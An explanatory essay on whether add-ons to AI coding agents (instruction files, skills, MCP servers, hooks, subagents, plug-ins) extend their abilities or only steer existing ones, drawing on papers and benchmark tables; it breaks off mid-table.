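# Whether plug-ins, skills and extensions change what AI coding agents can do

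## What can be added to a coding agent and how it reaches the model

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps through ordinary software called a harness. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and GitHub Copilot. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text, and setting up the agent afterwards doesn't change them. The harness is everything around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation), the tools, the loop that passes results back to the model, and the handling of the conversation history.

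Most harnesses accept add-ons. A programmer can write a file of project rules, install a folder of instructions for a recurring job, connect the agent to a database, or download a bundle that does all three. These add-ons don't change the model's weights, so they can make a difference only by changing the text that reaches the model or what happens when the harness acts on the model's output.

### The agent loop

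A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file itself, but it can produce a request, in an agreed format, for the harness to open one. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this process in Claude Code. The harness sends the model the user's request, the system prompt, the definitions of the available tools and the conversation history. The model returns prose, one or more tool requests, or both. The harness runs any requested tools, adds their output to the conversation as text, and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns no tool requests.

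In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. On the next turn, the model reads the file and its tests. It then edits the file, runs the tests again, and reports the fix in one sentence after they pass. The user can cap the number of tool turns, and a cap of two would have stopped the same model before the edit, leaving the bug unfixed.

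The harness does not have to carry out every request. If the user has blocked a tool, the harness returns a refusal instead of the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

All of this accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one step, so every add-on that works through text leaves less room for the rest. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive walk through a sample session, assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Near the limit, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older history with a summary, which may leave out an instruction from early in the session.

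### The kinds of add-on

The simplest addition is an instruction file, AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code), which is kept in a project's top-level directory and lists its build commands, conventions and rules. According to *@skills* (2026), a paper on sharing skills within teams, the harness loads the whole file with every message. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because each line uses tokens whether or not the task needs it, and a long file makes the model less likely to follow the lines that matter.

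A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and description, followed by its instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The instructions stay on disk until the user types the skill's name or the model matches the task to the description. Destefanis (2026) stresses in *Authoring Agent Skills* that this matching is probabilistic and that no compiler checks it. A description such as "Handles releases" gives the model nothing to match against, so the skill fails without any visible error.

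The failure can be common. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* describes a test in which Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, gave an agent a skill containing current documentation for the framework. The agent never called the skill in 56 percent of cases. An installed skill may therefore go unused, so anyone who compares an agent with and without a skill has to check that the skill loaded.

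A user gives an agent new tools by connecting it to a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use outside programs and data. One server might query a database, and another might post to Slack or control a web browser. The server makes the connection and handles authentication, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, so a password does not have to pass through the model.

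Hooks run whatever the model outputs. A hook is code that the harness executes at a fixed point, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool runs, and a hook of the latter sort can inspect the pending action and block it. Anthropic illustrates the difference with the rule "never edit .env", a file in which programmers commonly keep secrets. In an instruction file or a skill, the rule is a request. A hook that blocks the edit enforces it. (Some hooks pass the decision to a model, in which case the harness guarantees that the check happens but not how it comes out.)

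A subagent is a separate instance of a model that handles a side task for the main agent in its own context window. In Anthropic's sample session, one subagent reads 6,100 tokens of source files and adds only a 420-token summary to the main conversation.

A plug-in packages skills, tool servers, hooks and subagents so that a user can install them together, but it does nothing that its parts could not do separately. Until recently, each agent product required its own plug-in format. According to Digital Magazin's *GitHub Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026), GitHub, Amazon's AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format for bundles of skills and MCP servers on 6 August 2026, and Google joined as a maintainer the same day.

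"Editor extension" is a looser term. Some extensions, such as GitHub Copilot, are themselves harnesses that run inside the programmer's code editor. Others connect an existing agent to tools that editors use, such as a language server, the program that lets an editor underline type errors and jump to a function's definition. Once a user has connected a language server to Claude Code, the model receives type errors after each edit and can look up definitions directly, so it often doesn't need to read whole files.

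### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer has installed a skill for PDF files and an MCP server for the company's customer database, and asks Claude Code to fill in a PDF form with one customer's details. The database is hypothetical, but the skill is the worked example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the reference documentation for the skill format.

Before the developer types anything, the harness assembles the opening text. In the sample session, this includes a system prompt (4,200 tokens), a project instruction file (1,800), skill descriptions (450 in total) and a list of MCP tool names (120). At this stage, the model receives only the PDF skill's name and a short description of what it does (extract text, fill forms and merge documents) and when to use it (when the user mentions PDFs or forms). Anthropic estimates that each skill adds about 100 tokens, so a hundred skills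 would use about 10,000, or 5% of a 200,000-token context window.

The developer's request matches the skill's description, so the model outputs a command that prints SKILL.md. The harness runs the command, and the body of the skill enters the context window. The body refers to another file, FORMS.md, for form filling. This task needs it, so the model outputs a command to print that file too. If the developer had wanted only a summary of the PDF, FORMS.md would have stayed on disk and taken up no space in the context window.

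The skill also includes code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the essay that introduced the format, describes a bundled Python script that reads a PDF and extracts its form fields. The harness runs the script and returns the list of fields to the model, without loading the script or the PDF into the context window.

The next step is to get the customer's record from the database. So far the window has held only the name of the query tool, so the harness now loads the tool's full definition, which specifies the inputs it accepts. The model outputs a query, and the MCP server logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the record as text. With the record and the list of fields both in the window, the model requests a run of the skill's form-filling script and finishes with a line of prose.

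| Stage | What enters the context window | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Name and description of each skill | 100 per skill |
| Session starts | Names of MCP tools | 120 in the sample session |
| Task matches a skill | Body of SKILL.md | Under 5,000 |
| Skill points to a reference file | The file's text, once the model requests it | None until then; often 2,000 or more |
| Harness runs a bundled script | The script's output | Length of the output |
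| Model calls an MCP tool | The tool's definition, then its result | Length of both |

These figures are rough, and Anthropic's publications differ on them. *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives about 50 tokens for the name and description and about 500 for a full SKILL.md. The one skill that loads in the sample session takes 620 tokens, so 5,000 is better read as an upper limit than as a typical size.

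When Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it restores the bodies of skills already in use, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in all, and drops the oldest first. It does not restore the list of skill descriptions, so a skill the agent has not yet used can disappear from the model's context even though its folder is still on the disk.

### Instructions, information, code and access

The form-filling request drew on four things: instructions for doing the job, information about the customer and the form, executable code, and access to a database that the model could not otherwise reach. An add-on can supply any of these, and a sufficiently good model could do without some more easily than others.

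Much of what people write in skills is instructions on how to proceed, and a model might have taken the same steps unprompted. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) analysed 180 skill files by hand and identified six categories of content. Five cover how the work is done: scope, execution, output quality, agent behaviour, and coordination with the user. The sixth is domain knowledge.

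Information also arrives as text, but a model cannot always replace it by reasoning. A clever model can work out a sensible order for a release checklist, but not the column names of a private database. Some information has never been public, and some is newer than the model's training, which is why Anthropic publishes a skill containing current reference material for its own programming interface. Jones observes in *Agent Skills* that an agent may be able to do a task without knowing a particular team's process or what that team regards as a good result.

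Code is harder to classify, because models can write it themselves. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's styling to slides, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for later use. Anthropic rightly gives this as an example of a good skill, but it only added consistency and saved tokens, since the model had already written the script several times. Other skills contain much more, such as one for RNA sequencing that has over 2,500 lines and coordinates several specialist programs. A model without it would have to reconstruct a good deal before starting the task.

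Access means credentials, private data and live services. The quality of the model matters least here, because better programming ability cannot open a connection that the harness does not provide. A skill does not provide one by itself either. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, but through Anthropic's API it runs in a container with no network access. A bundled script that calls a web service can therefore work in Claude Code but must fail through the API, even with the same model and files.

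Destefanis sorts add-ons by who or what triggers them. The following overview of Claude Code combines that classification with the four things add-ons can supply.

| Add-on | What sets it going | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The harness, with every message | Instructions, information |
| Skill | The model, by matching the description, or the user, by name | Instructions, information, code |
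| MCP server | The model, by calling a tool | Access, and the information that comes back |
| Language server | The harness after an edit, or the model on request | Information |
| Hook | The harness, at a fixed event | Code, including code that blocks an action |
| Subagent | The model or the user, by delegating | Instructions, and a fresh context window |
| Plug-in | The user, by installing it | Whatever its parts supply |

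Subagents and hooks don't fit the division well. Subagents mainly provide more context space, and a hook that blocks a command reduces what the agent can do.

### Where the skill format came from and how far it has spread

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, which handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. It released the skills format in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills within weeks and wrote loaders for rival agents, including Codex. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025, and by 20 December OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation (Willison, 2025).

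On 22 October 2026 Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, according to Anthropic, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted skills, and users had installed the 1 million published skills nearly 280 million times.

Other counts differ widely, mostly because they count different things. *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset covering public GitHub repositories, contains 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from July 2026, of which about half (1,877,981) are distinct. A crawl in the same month for *@skills* found only 56,804 skills in the index of skills.sh, the dominant registry. Developers usually reuse a skill by copying it. Gao and colleagues traced 3,709 skills in ordinary software projects back to that registry and found that 70.3 percent were near-verbatim copies.

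*After the Party* (2026) tracks uneven growth in the public skill registry of OpenClaw, an agent that went viral in the first half of 2026. The number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days, but new listings per month then fell from their spring peak. The most popular 10 percent of skills accounted for 47 percent of all downloads.

### The question and three answers

Anthropic has described the effect of these additions on an agent in two ways that are in tension. Its 2025 essay describes the PDF skill as giving Claude "new abilities", since Claude could already understand PDFs but had limited means of manipulating them. *Steering Claude Code*, published eight months later, lists skills, hooks and instruction files among the ways to influence Claude's behaviour, but says the choice of model and effort level is what serves to "control how capable it is".

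There are three views on whether an add-on changes what a coding agent can do or only how the agent uses abilities the model already has. The first is that add-ons supply only context and instructions, so any ability the agent shows is the model's own. The second is that tools and access extend what the agent can do, because some tasks are impossible without them however good the model is. The third is that ability belongs to a model and its software together, so asking what the model can do alone is asking about a different system.

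## The case that add-ons only supply context and instructions

A skill's instructions add text to the model's input without changing its weights. A model with weights θ gives each possible output y a probability p_θ(y | x), given input x. With a skill s in the context window, that probability becomes p_θ(y | s, x).

On the context-only view, anything an agent does well with a skill relies on abilities the model already had. For example, a skill might advise the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it. This advice helps only if the model can already write a test that triggers the bug, interpret the failure and change the right line. A much weaker model given the same file would probably fail to fix the bug.

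However, identical weights show only that the model would always have produced this output from this input, which doesn't settle whether it had the ability before anyone wrote the input. A buyer can rely on a pocket calculator to answer any sum. A new computer can already run every program that anyone will ever write for it, but that doesn't help a buyer who needs one of those programs today. The context-only view is informative if a model is like the calculator, but nearly empty if it is like the computer.

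### Latent and absent abilities

The usual way to address this gap is to distinguish latent abilities from absent ones. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities between models, define a capability as a measurable behaviour. A model has the capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and the result holds despite small changes in wording. The capability is latent if prompting or steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it.

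They also define a measure based on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model M into a usable assistant M*. For a capability that M* has, with score m on question q under prompt p, the gain is

Δ = average of [m(M*; q, p) − m(M; q, p)].

If Δ is at or below a small threshold, the raw model already had the capability to nearly the same degree, and Balasubramanian and colleagues call the capability "atomic". If Δ is larger, post-training made a real difference.

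A prompt can greatly improve a model's results without changing its weights. Asked for the answer alone, Qwen1.5-14B solved 16.0% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Prompted to reason step by step, it solved 77.3%. The same change took gemma-2-9B from 3.0% to 66.6%, but the smaller gemma-2-2B only from 5.8% to 13.3%, and on another set of word problems the smaller model got worse. The prompts were much the same, so the difference in gains must come from the models, as the context-only view predicts.

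Part of this view is true by definition. If "latent" means that a prompt can bring an ability out, then a skill made of instructions can only bring out latent abilities, whatever an experiment finds. A model may also have abilities that the prompts people have tried don't bring out. Balasubramanian and colleagues used steering to raise a raw model's score on a maths test to 71.3%. The model, Qwen3-14B-Base, had scored 61.1% with step-by-step prompting, and its post-trained version scored 67.8%. They describe their own definitions as "functionally incomplete".

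Watching a model fail doesn't settle the matter either, because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical from outside, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They propose measuring how much information training puts into the weights, which should be more when training teaches an ability than when it elicits one. Their measure adds up the bits needed to encode each training answer, given the model's prediction just before it learns from that answer, and subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. A well-predicted answer needs few bits. If 100 training answers took 80 bits and the finished model would need 0.5 bits for each of 100 new answers, training put in 80 − 50 = 30 bits of usable information.

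This measure applies to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). A skill doesn't change the model's weights, but the idea still loosely applies. If a skill gets its whole effect from the sentence "run the tests before you finish", it contains almost no information about the task, so nearly everything else needed to do it must come from the model. That inference is much weaker for a skill with thousands of lines.

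### When a skill makes an ability reliable

Suppose a model solves a certain programming task in 20% of single tries. Ten independent tries all fail with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so the model solves the task at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, about 89%. Now a skill lifts single tries to 90%. Someone who measures single tries sees a jump from 20% to 90% and may well think that the agent has gained an ability. But the model reached almost the same figure without the skill, given ten tries. The skill made an existing ability reliable. (That is worth having. Ten tries cost roughly ten times as much, and something has to pick out the one that worked, which automatic tests can do only where somebody has written them.)

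Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the general formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries at success rate p, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to decide which tasks are within a model's reach. They count a task as out of reach if p is below about 2.3%, because if a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/128. They count a task as feasible if p is at least 12.5%, which gives one expected success in eight tries. By this standard, the task in the example was feasible before anyone installed the skill.

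The calculation holds for a single task, but published pass rates are averages over many. An agent that always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 80 also has a pass rate of 20%, and giving it ten tries at each task doesn't raise that rate. If a skill then lifts this agent to 90%, it now always or nearly always solves about 70 tasks that it never solved before, so it is wrong to say the skill only made it more reliable. Distinguishing this agent from one that solves each task 20% of the time requires running both repeatedly on each task without the skill.

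Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that a model gains a genuinely new capability when it becomes much more reliable at steps it can already perform, which is difficult to square with the context-only view. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, about 0.0024, or once in about 400 tries. At 70% per step, the probability is 0.7^5, about 0.168, which makes the problem feasible although no step is new. The researchers tested the idea with reinforcement learning, which, unlike an add-on, changes the model's weights. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

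The arithmetic is the same whether training or a skill makes the steps more reliable. Coding tasks often have far more than five steps. A chain of 20 succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 67% of the time if each is 98% reliable. These figures treat the steps as independent, which is a simplification because real agents can notice a failed step and redo it. A defender of the context-only view can reply that the model could already take every step without the skill. That's true, but people can still disagree about whether a model "can" do a task it completes once in 400 tries.

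### What it means to say that a model can do something

A single success doesn't show that a system can do a task. A program that prints random characters could happen to print a working web server, but nobody would say that it can write one. A single failure is also weak evidence of inability, since people and models both fail at things they can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion.

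On a common philosophical account, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. Those conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings for sampling the model's output. The context-only view adds installed skills to the list. On this view, skills help the model use an ability it already has, just as good light helps someone see more of a painting.

Counting a model as able to do a task if it succeeds under "some conditions" is too broad, because a skill that contains the finished patch for a bug will make almost any model fix that bug reliably. An older philosophical idea helps narrow the definition: to be able to do something is to succeed if one tries. It is doubtful that a model tries in any full sense, but one can test whether its output is best explained as directed at the task. The output should change when something that matters to the answer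 changes, and stay the same when the request is reworded without changing its meaning. If a tester moves the bug to another function, an agent that still submits the old patch was copying, while one that writes a new, correct patch has shown an ability of its own, even if it needed the skill to get started.

Some instructions get the model to attempt the right task, as a few worked examples in a prompt often do, while others make it more likely to succeed once it is attempting that task, as step-by-step reasoning does. Low scores without a skill may therefore mean only that the model was attempting a different task.

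Which conditions are suitable depends on why someone is asking, not on the model's weights. A company choosing an agent wants to know what it will do in the company's own set-up, and can ignore a prompt that its staff would never write. Researchers comparing two models have reason to give each the conditions that suit it best, because the same prompt may help one and hinder the other. Someone assessing danger needs to consider any conditions that a determined attacker could arrange, including a skill that nobody has written yet. A filter that blocked every harmful output would make the product safe in that respect, but the model behind it would still be able to produce those outputs. The context-only view is therefore better suited to comparing models and assessing danger than to choosing an agent.

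### Facts that are missing from the weights

A skill may describe a private programming interface or a library released after the model's training ended. Resampling doesn't help in these cases, because the model has practically no chance of producing an internal function's name that was in neither its training data nor its prompt. If the chance of success on each attempt, p, is zero, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero for every k.

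Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, explain why a better model can't make up for information missing from the prompt. They separate working out which task the user means from carrying it out, and treat the prompt as a channel that transmits a limited amount of information. In their example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. True severities of 0.31 and 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1, are both reported as a 4, so a system that receives only the number has to treat the two patients alike, however good it is. Programming has many similar cases. Two companies can make the same request for a refund feature but need different code because their payment systems differ. A skill with the right documentation gives the agent the information it needs to distinguish the two cases.

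Defenders of this view reply that supplying a fact is different from supplying an ability. A programmer in a new job can't use the company's payment system without its documentation, but the documentation doesn't teach them to program. The hard part is reading an unfamiliar interface and writing correct code for it, and that ability comes from the model's weights. This seems right, and the view already allowed for add-ons that supply context as well as instructions. But its defenders then can't describe every gain from a skill as making an existing ability reliable, because a model that has the ability still can't do the task if it lacks the necessary facts.

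Putting facts in a prompt also cannot fully replace training. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can take in only a limited amount of new information from a learned prefix to its input, however long the prefix is. The text of a skill is a more restricted kind of prefix, so the limit should apply to skills too.

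### Scripts inside a skill

Scripts are harder to fit into the context-only view because the harness runs them, rather than giving them to the model as instructions. When the script in the PDF skill correctly extracts a form's fields, the script's author deserves the credit for that step.

The best reply is that the model could often have written the script itself, as Claude did with the slide-styling script. One can test this for other scripts by asking the model to write an equivalent without the skill, allowing it a fair number of tries. If it succeeds, the script only stores work the model could have done. The result is hard to predict for something as long as the RNA-sequencing skill, and if the model fails, part of the ability it showed with the skill came from outside it.

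Theorists also distinguish what a model computes from what the code around it computes. Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory could simulate a universal computer, a machine able to run any program. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) judged that result weaker because it relied on ordinary text-matching code for some of the computation. By the same standard, the view that add-ons only supply context and instructions covers a skill's instructions and information and the model's decision to run a script, but not what the script does.

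### A prompt that works as a program

The remaining objection concerns the word "only". Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. A computable function is one that some program could work out, given enough time and memory. According to the theorem, there is a finite transformer Γ such that for every computable function φ there is a finite prompt π_φ, and for every input x on which φ is defined,

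readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x).

Here `tokenize` turns the input into tokens, `generate_Γ` runs the transformer until it stops generating, and `readout` extracts the answer from the output. Γ is chosen before the function, and the prompt before the input, so one Γ works for all functions and each prompt works for all inputs to its function.

In the proof, the prompt is a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions are to move left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. Every computable function has a program for this machine, and 23 distinct tokens are enough to write any such program as a prompt. They constructed Γ to carry out the program. Γ has no tapes, so it writes down each step and uses that record to compute what every cell now holds and which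 instruction comes next.

A program that flips one bit needs five instructions, leaving aside how the proof encodes the input:

| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell holds 1, jump to 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | Halt |
| 3 | Write 0 |
| 4 | Halt |

Given a 1, the transformer Γ records the jump, writes 0, halts and outputs 0. With a different list of instructions in the prompt, the same weights would multiply numbers or sort names. Γ's weights can't store all the functions, since the weights are finite and there are infinitely many functions. The prompt can't be a list of answers either, because it is finite and has to work for infinitely many inputs.

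Changing the prompt can completely change which function a model computes, without changing any of its weights. However, Qiu and colleagues designed Γ's weights to run programs rather than training them, and they assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a transformer uses earlier text). The proof does not show that a commercial model would follow such a prompt without errors.

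Experiments on trained models partly close that gap. Schuurmans and colleagues found one system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols in a string and adds one or two symbols to the end. A simple procedure then moves along by one symbol and feeds the model the next pair. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for a Llama 4 model with 1,857 rules. They then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, by learning a codebook that translates the machine's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. The codebook may do some of the computation, since they trained it on those same rules. They conclude that training adds no computational power but does add "programmability",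 the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

This is like the new computer described at the start of the section. If an untrained network can compute anything given the right prompt, then the existence of such a prompt is a useless test of a coding agent. The context-only view has to be about prompts that people can find and that are short enough to use, and these are much less powerful. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary text prompts for a transformer with fixed weights, and limits the prompt's length to a polynomial in the length of the answers. Under that limit, prompts can't make a transformer solve every task, and finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. This is consistent with the result from Qiu and colleagues, who built their transformer for the purpose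 and let the prompt be as long as the function requires.

Yu and colleagues proved that a transformer that fails a long task without a prompt will, with high probability, still fail with a short one, because a short prompt has little effect on the later part of a long output. That favours the context-only view, since a skill is usually short and the work it guides is long. But the theorem applies to a model that writes its whole answer from one prompt. A coding agent receives new text after every tool call, and a skill of a few lines can determine which tools it calls.

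## The case that tools extend what an agent can do

A shell lets an agent run programs with text commands. Without one, an agent can describe a project's tests but can't find out which pass, and rewording the prompt doesn't help. People who believe tools extend what an agent can do cite cases like this, and argue that instructions only draw on what the model could already do.

### Results that a model could only guess

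Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They compared a model that can only write text with the same model connected to a tool, such as a Python interpreter. They start from the model's support, the set of outputs y that it produces with more than zero probability in response to a prompt x:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so its support includes almost any text, even answers that it would never produce in practice. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which keeps only outputs with a probability of at least some threshold ε:

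supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }.

One theorem states that for some ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's, so the tool adds some outputs to that set and removes none.

To prove that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box H that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string again if it receives the same input. The task is to report H(x). A model that can call H gets the string for certain, while a model that can't has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. If y* is a complete correct output, then

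p_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2^−m.

For m = 20, the guess succeeds about once in a million tries. If the tool-using model produces y* half the time, then with a threshold of 1%, for example, y* is in its empirical support but not in the text-only model's.

This part of the proof is sound, but a random oracle is unusual because there is no procedure for working out its answers. Lin and Xu call it an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. But SHA-256 has a published algorithm, so a model could in principle work through it in text, at great length. Information stored elsewhere is more like a random oracle, such as the customer's record in the earlier PDF form example. A model with no connection to the database could only guess what that record contains.

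### Computations too long to write out

For real computations, the stronger argument is about how many tokens a solution takes. Lin and Xu treat two outputs as the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in B tokens or fewer, counting the prompt, the model's own text, and all the tool's input and output.

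Suppose a task requires checking every number from 1 to 10 million. An agent that can run Python can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and the loop would be about as short for a billion numbers. A model that checks the numbers in prose needs at least one token for each, so it needs at least fifty times a context window of 200,000 tokens. A larger window raises the limit, but any finite window is too small for some range of numbers.

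Lin and Xu's other example is solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. One call to a numerical library does it, while elimination by hand takes on the order of a billion operations. But the equations have a million coefficients, and the prompt counts toward the budget. Pasting them in would fill the context window several times over, with or without a tool. The library call is feasible only if the program reads the coefficients from a file. Coding agents normally work this way, so access to files matters here as much as the ability to compute.

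### Tools can also make a model worse

The other half of the theorem, that adding a tool removes nothing, has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model can always ignore its tool, so it can still write anything it could write before. This shows only that each text-only answer keeps a probability above zero, while the theorem requires that probability to stay above ε.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in text 60% of the time. With a search tool connected, it searches in two thirds of its attempts and answers directly in the rest. The probability of a correct direct answer falls to 20%, which removes that answer from the empirical support at ε = 0.5. This does no harm if the searches lead to correct answers, but if they return misleading pages, the model does worse with the tool than without it. The proof does not rule this out.

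The argument about budgets has a similar gap. Tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so they use up some of B. A strategy that only just fits without the tools may not fit once the harness adds several thousand tokens of descriptions.

### The experiment on maths problems

Lin and Xu also tested their claim. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. They then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which worked in text, on two years of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in a given number of tries.

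| Tries | AIME 2024, with Python / text only | AIME 2025, with Python / text only | Omni-MATH, with Python / text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 / 80.5 | 87.9 / 72.6 | 68.7 / 51.5 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

The text-only model did not catch up when it had many tries, as it should have if the interpreter had only made existing abilities more reliable. On AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH, 256 tries in text did slightly worse than eight with Python. Omni-MATH is the better evidence, because each year of AIME has only 30 problems and the gaps at 256 tries are just two and three problems. Within 256 tries, the model could solve 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems only with Python and 1.8% only without it. Python's advantage was also about 9 points on the problems least suited to computation, where the model often used short programs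 to test a conjecture before trying to prove it.

However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the model with Python also had extra training that the text-only model did not. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning on text alone improves a model's first try but often lowers its score over hundreds of tries, so training alone probably doesn't explain the gap at 256 tries. Running the trained model with its interpreter switched off would have been a cleaner test.

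### What is left for an add-on to supply

The theorem compares a model that can't run code with one that can, but Claude Code and Codex can run code before a user installs anything. Either agent can hash a file, loop over 10 million numbers or call a numerical library, and if it lacks a tool it can often write one. An extra tool can still let the agent reach something the shell can't, give it information it couldn't otherwise find, or save tokens and steps.

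*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that have no shell, only a shell, or a shell with extra tools. The researchers tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 coding and office tasks in a simulated software company. One version of the agent had 60 typed tools, each of which performs one kind of operation with a fixed set of inputs. Another had only bash, a standard shell. Other versions combined the two, or let the model write programs that could do nothing except call the typed tools.

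| Tools available | Opus 4.8 score (%) | GPT-5.5 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 |
| Bash only | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 |

Replacing the typed tools with a shell raised scores by more than 20 points, which supports the view that tools matter. Giving the typed tools back to an agent that had a shell did not detectably improve its score. Being able to write programs wasn't enough by itself, since agents whose programs could use only the 60 tools scored much lower than agents with bash. Mak and colleagues also encouraged agents to write reusable tools and save them for later tasks. Opus 4.8 wrote 21 and reused 12, but scored 67.1%, no better than with plain bash.

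Access is different, because an agent can't create its own credentials for someone else's system. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave agents one fixed job on a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Some agents used GitHub's official MCP server and others used gh, GitHub's command-line program. Two of the seven harnesses didn't support MCP and still completed every run, so the job required a credential for the repository but not MCP.

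A mistake in the experiment supports the same point. In one configuration, the researchers gave the MCP server the name of the variable that held the credential instead of the credential itself. GitHub refused every call, and the agent finished only part of the job. The only sign of an error in the run's record was a remark in the agent's closing message. With the correct credential, the agent completed the job in three out of three runs of the same configuration. Anyone who saw only the original score could have attributed the failure to a limit of the model or of MCP.

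### A shell alone against a richer set of tools

In 2024, specialised tools helped coding agents that already had a shell. The developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, replaced the plain shell with commands they had designed for language models to view, search and edit files. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that this raised SWE-agent's score by 10.7 points on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues.

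Later models needed less help from specialised tools. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 of these issues, with bash as its only tool. *SWE-ABS* (2026) puts the figure at 58.0% under stricter tests, because some patches that passed the original tests were wrong. The same model might still have done better with specialised tools.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a harness in which they could swap one part at a time, and ran four models with either bash alone or a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files. Three of the models were from the Nemotron-3 family and ranged from 30 to 550 billion parameters. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

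| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set / bash only (%) | Terminal-Bench, full set / bash only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 / 10.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 / 42.4 | 28.1 / 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 / 69.4 | 44.9 / 50.6 |
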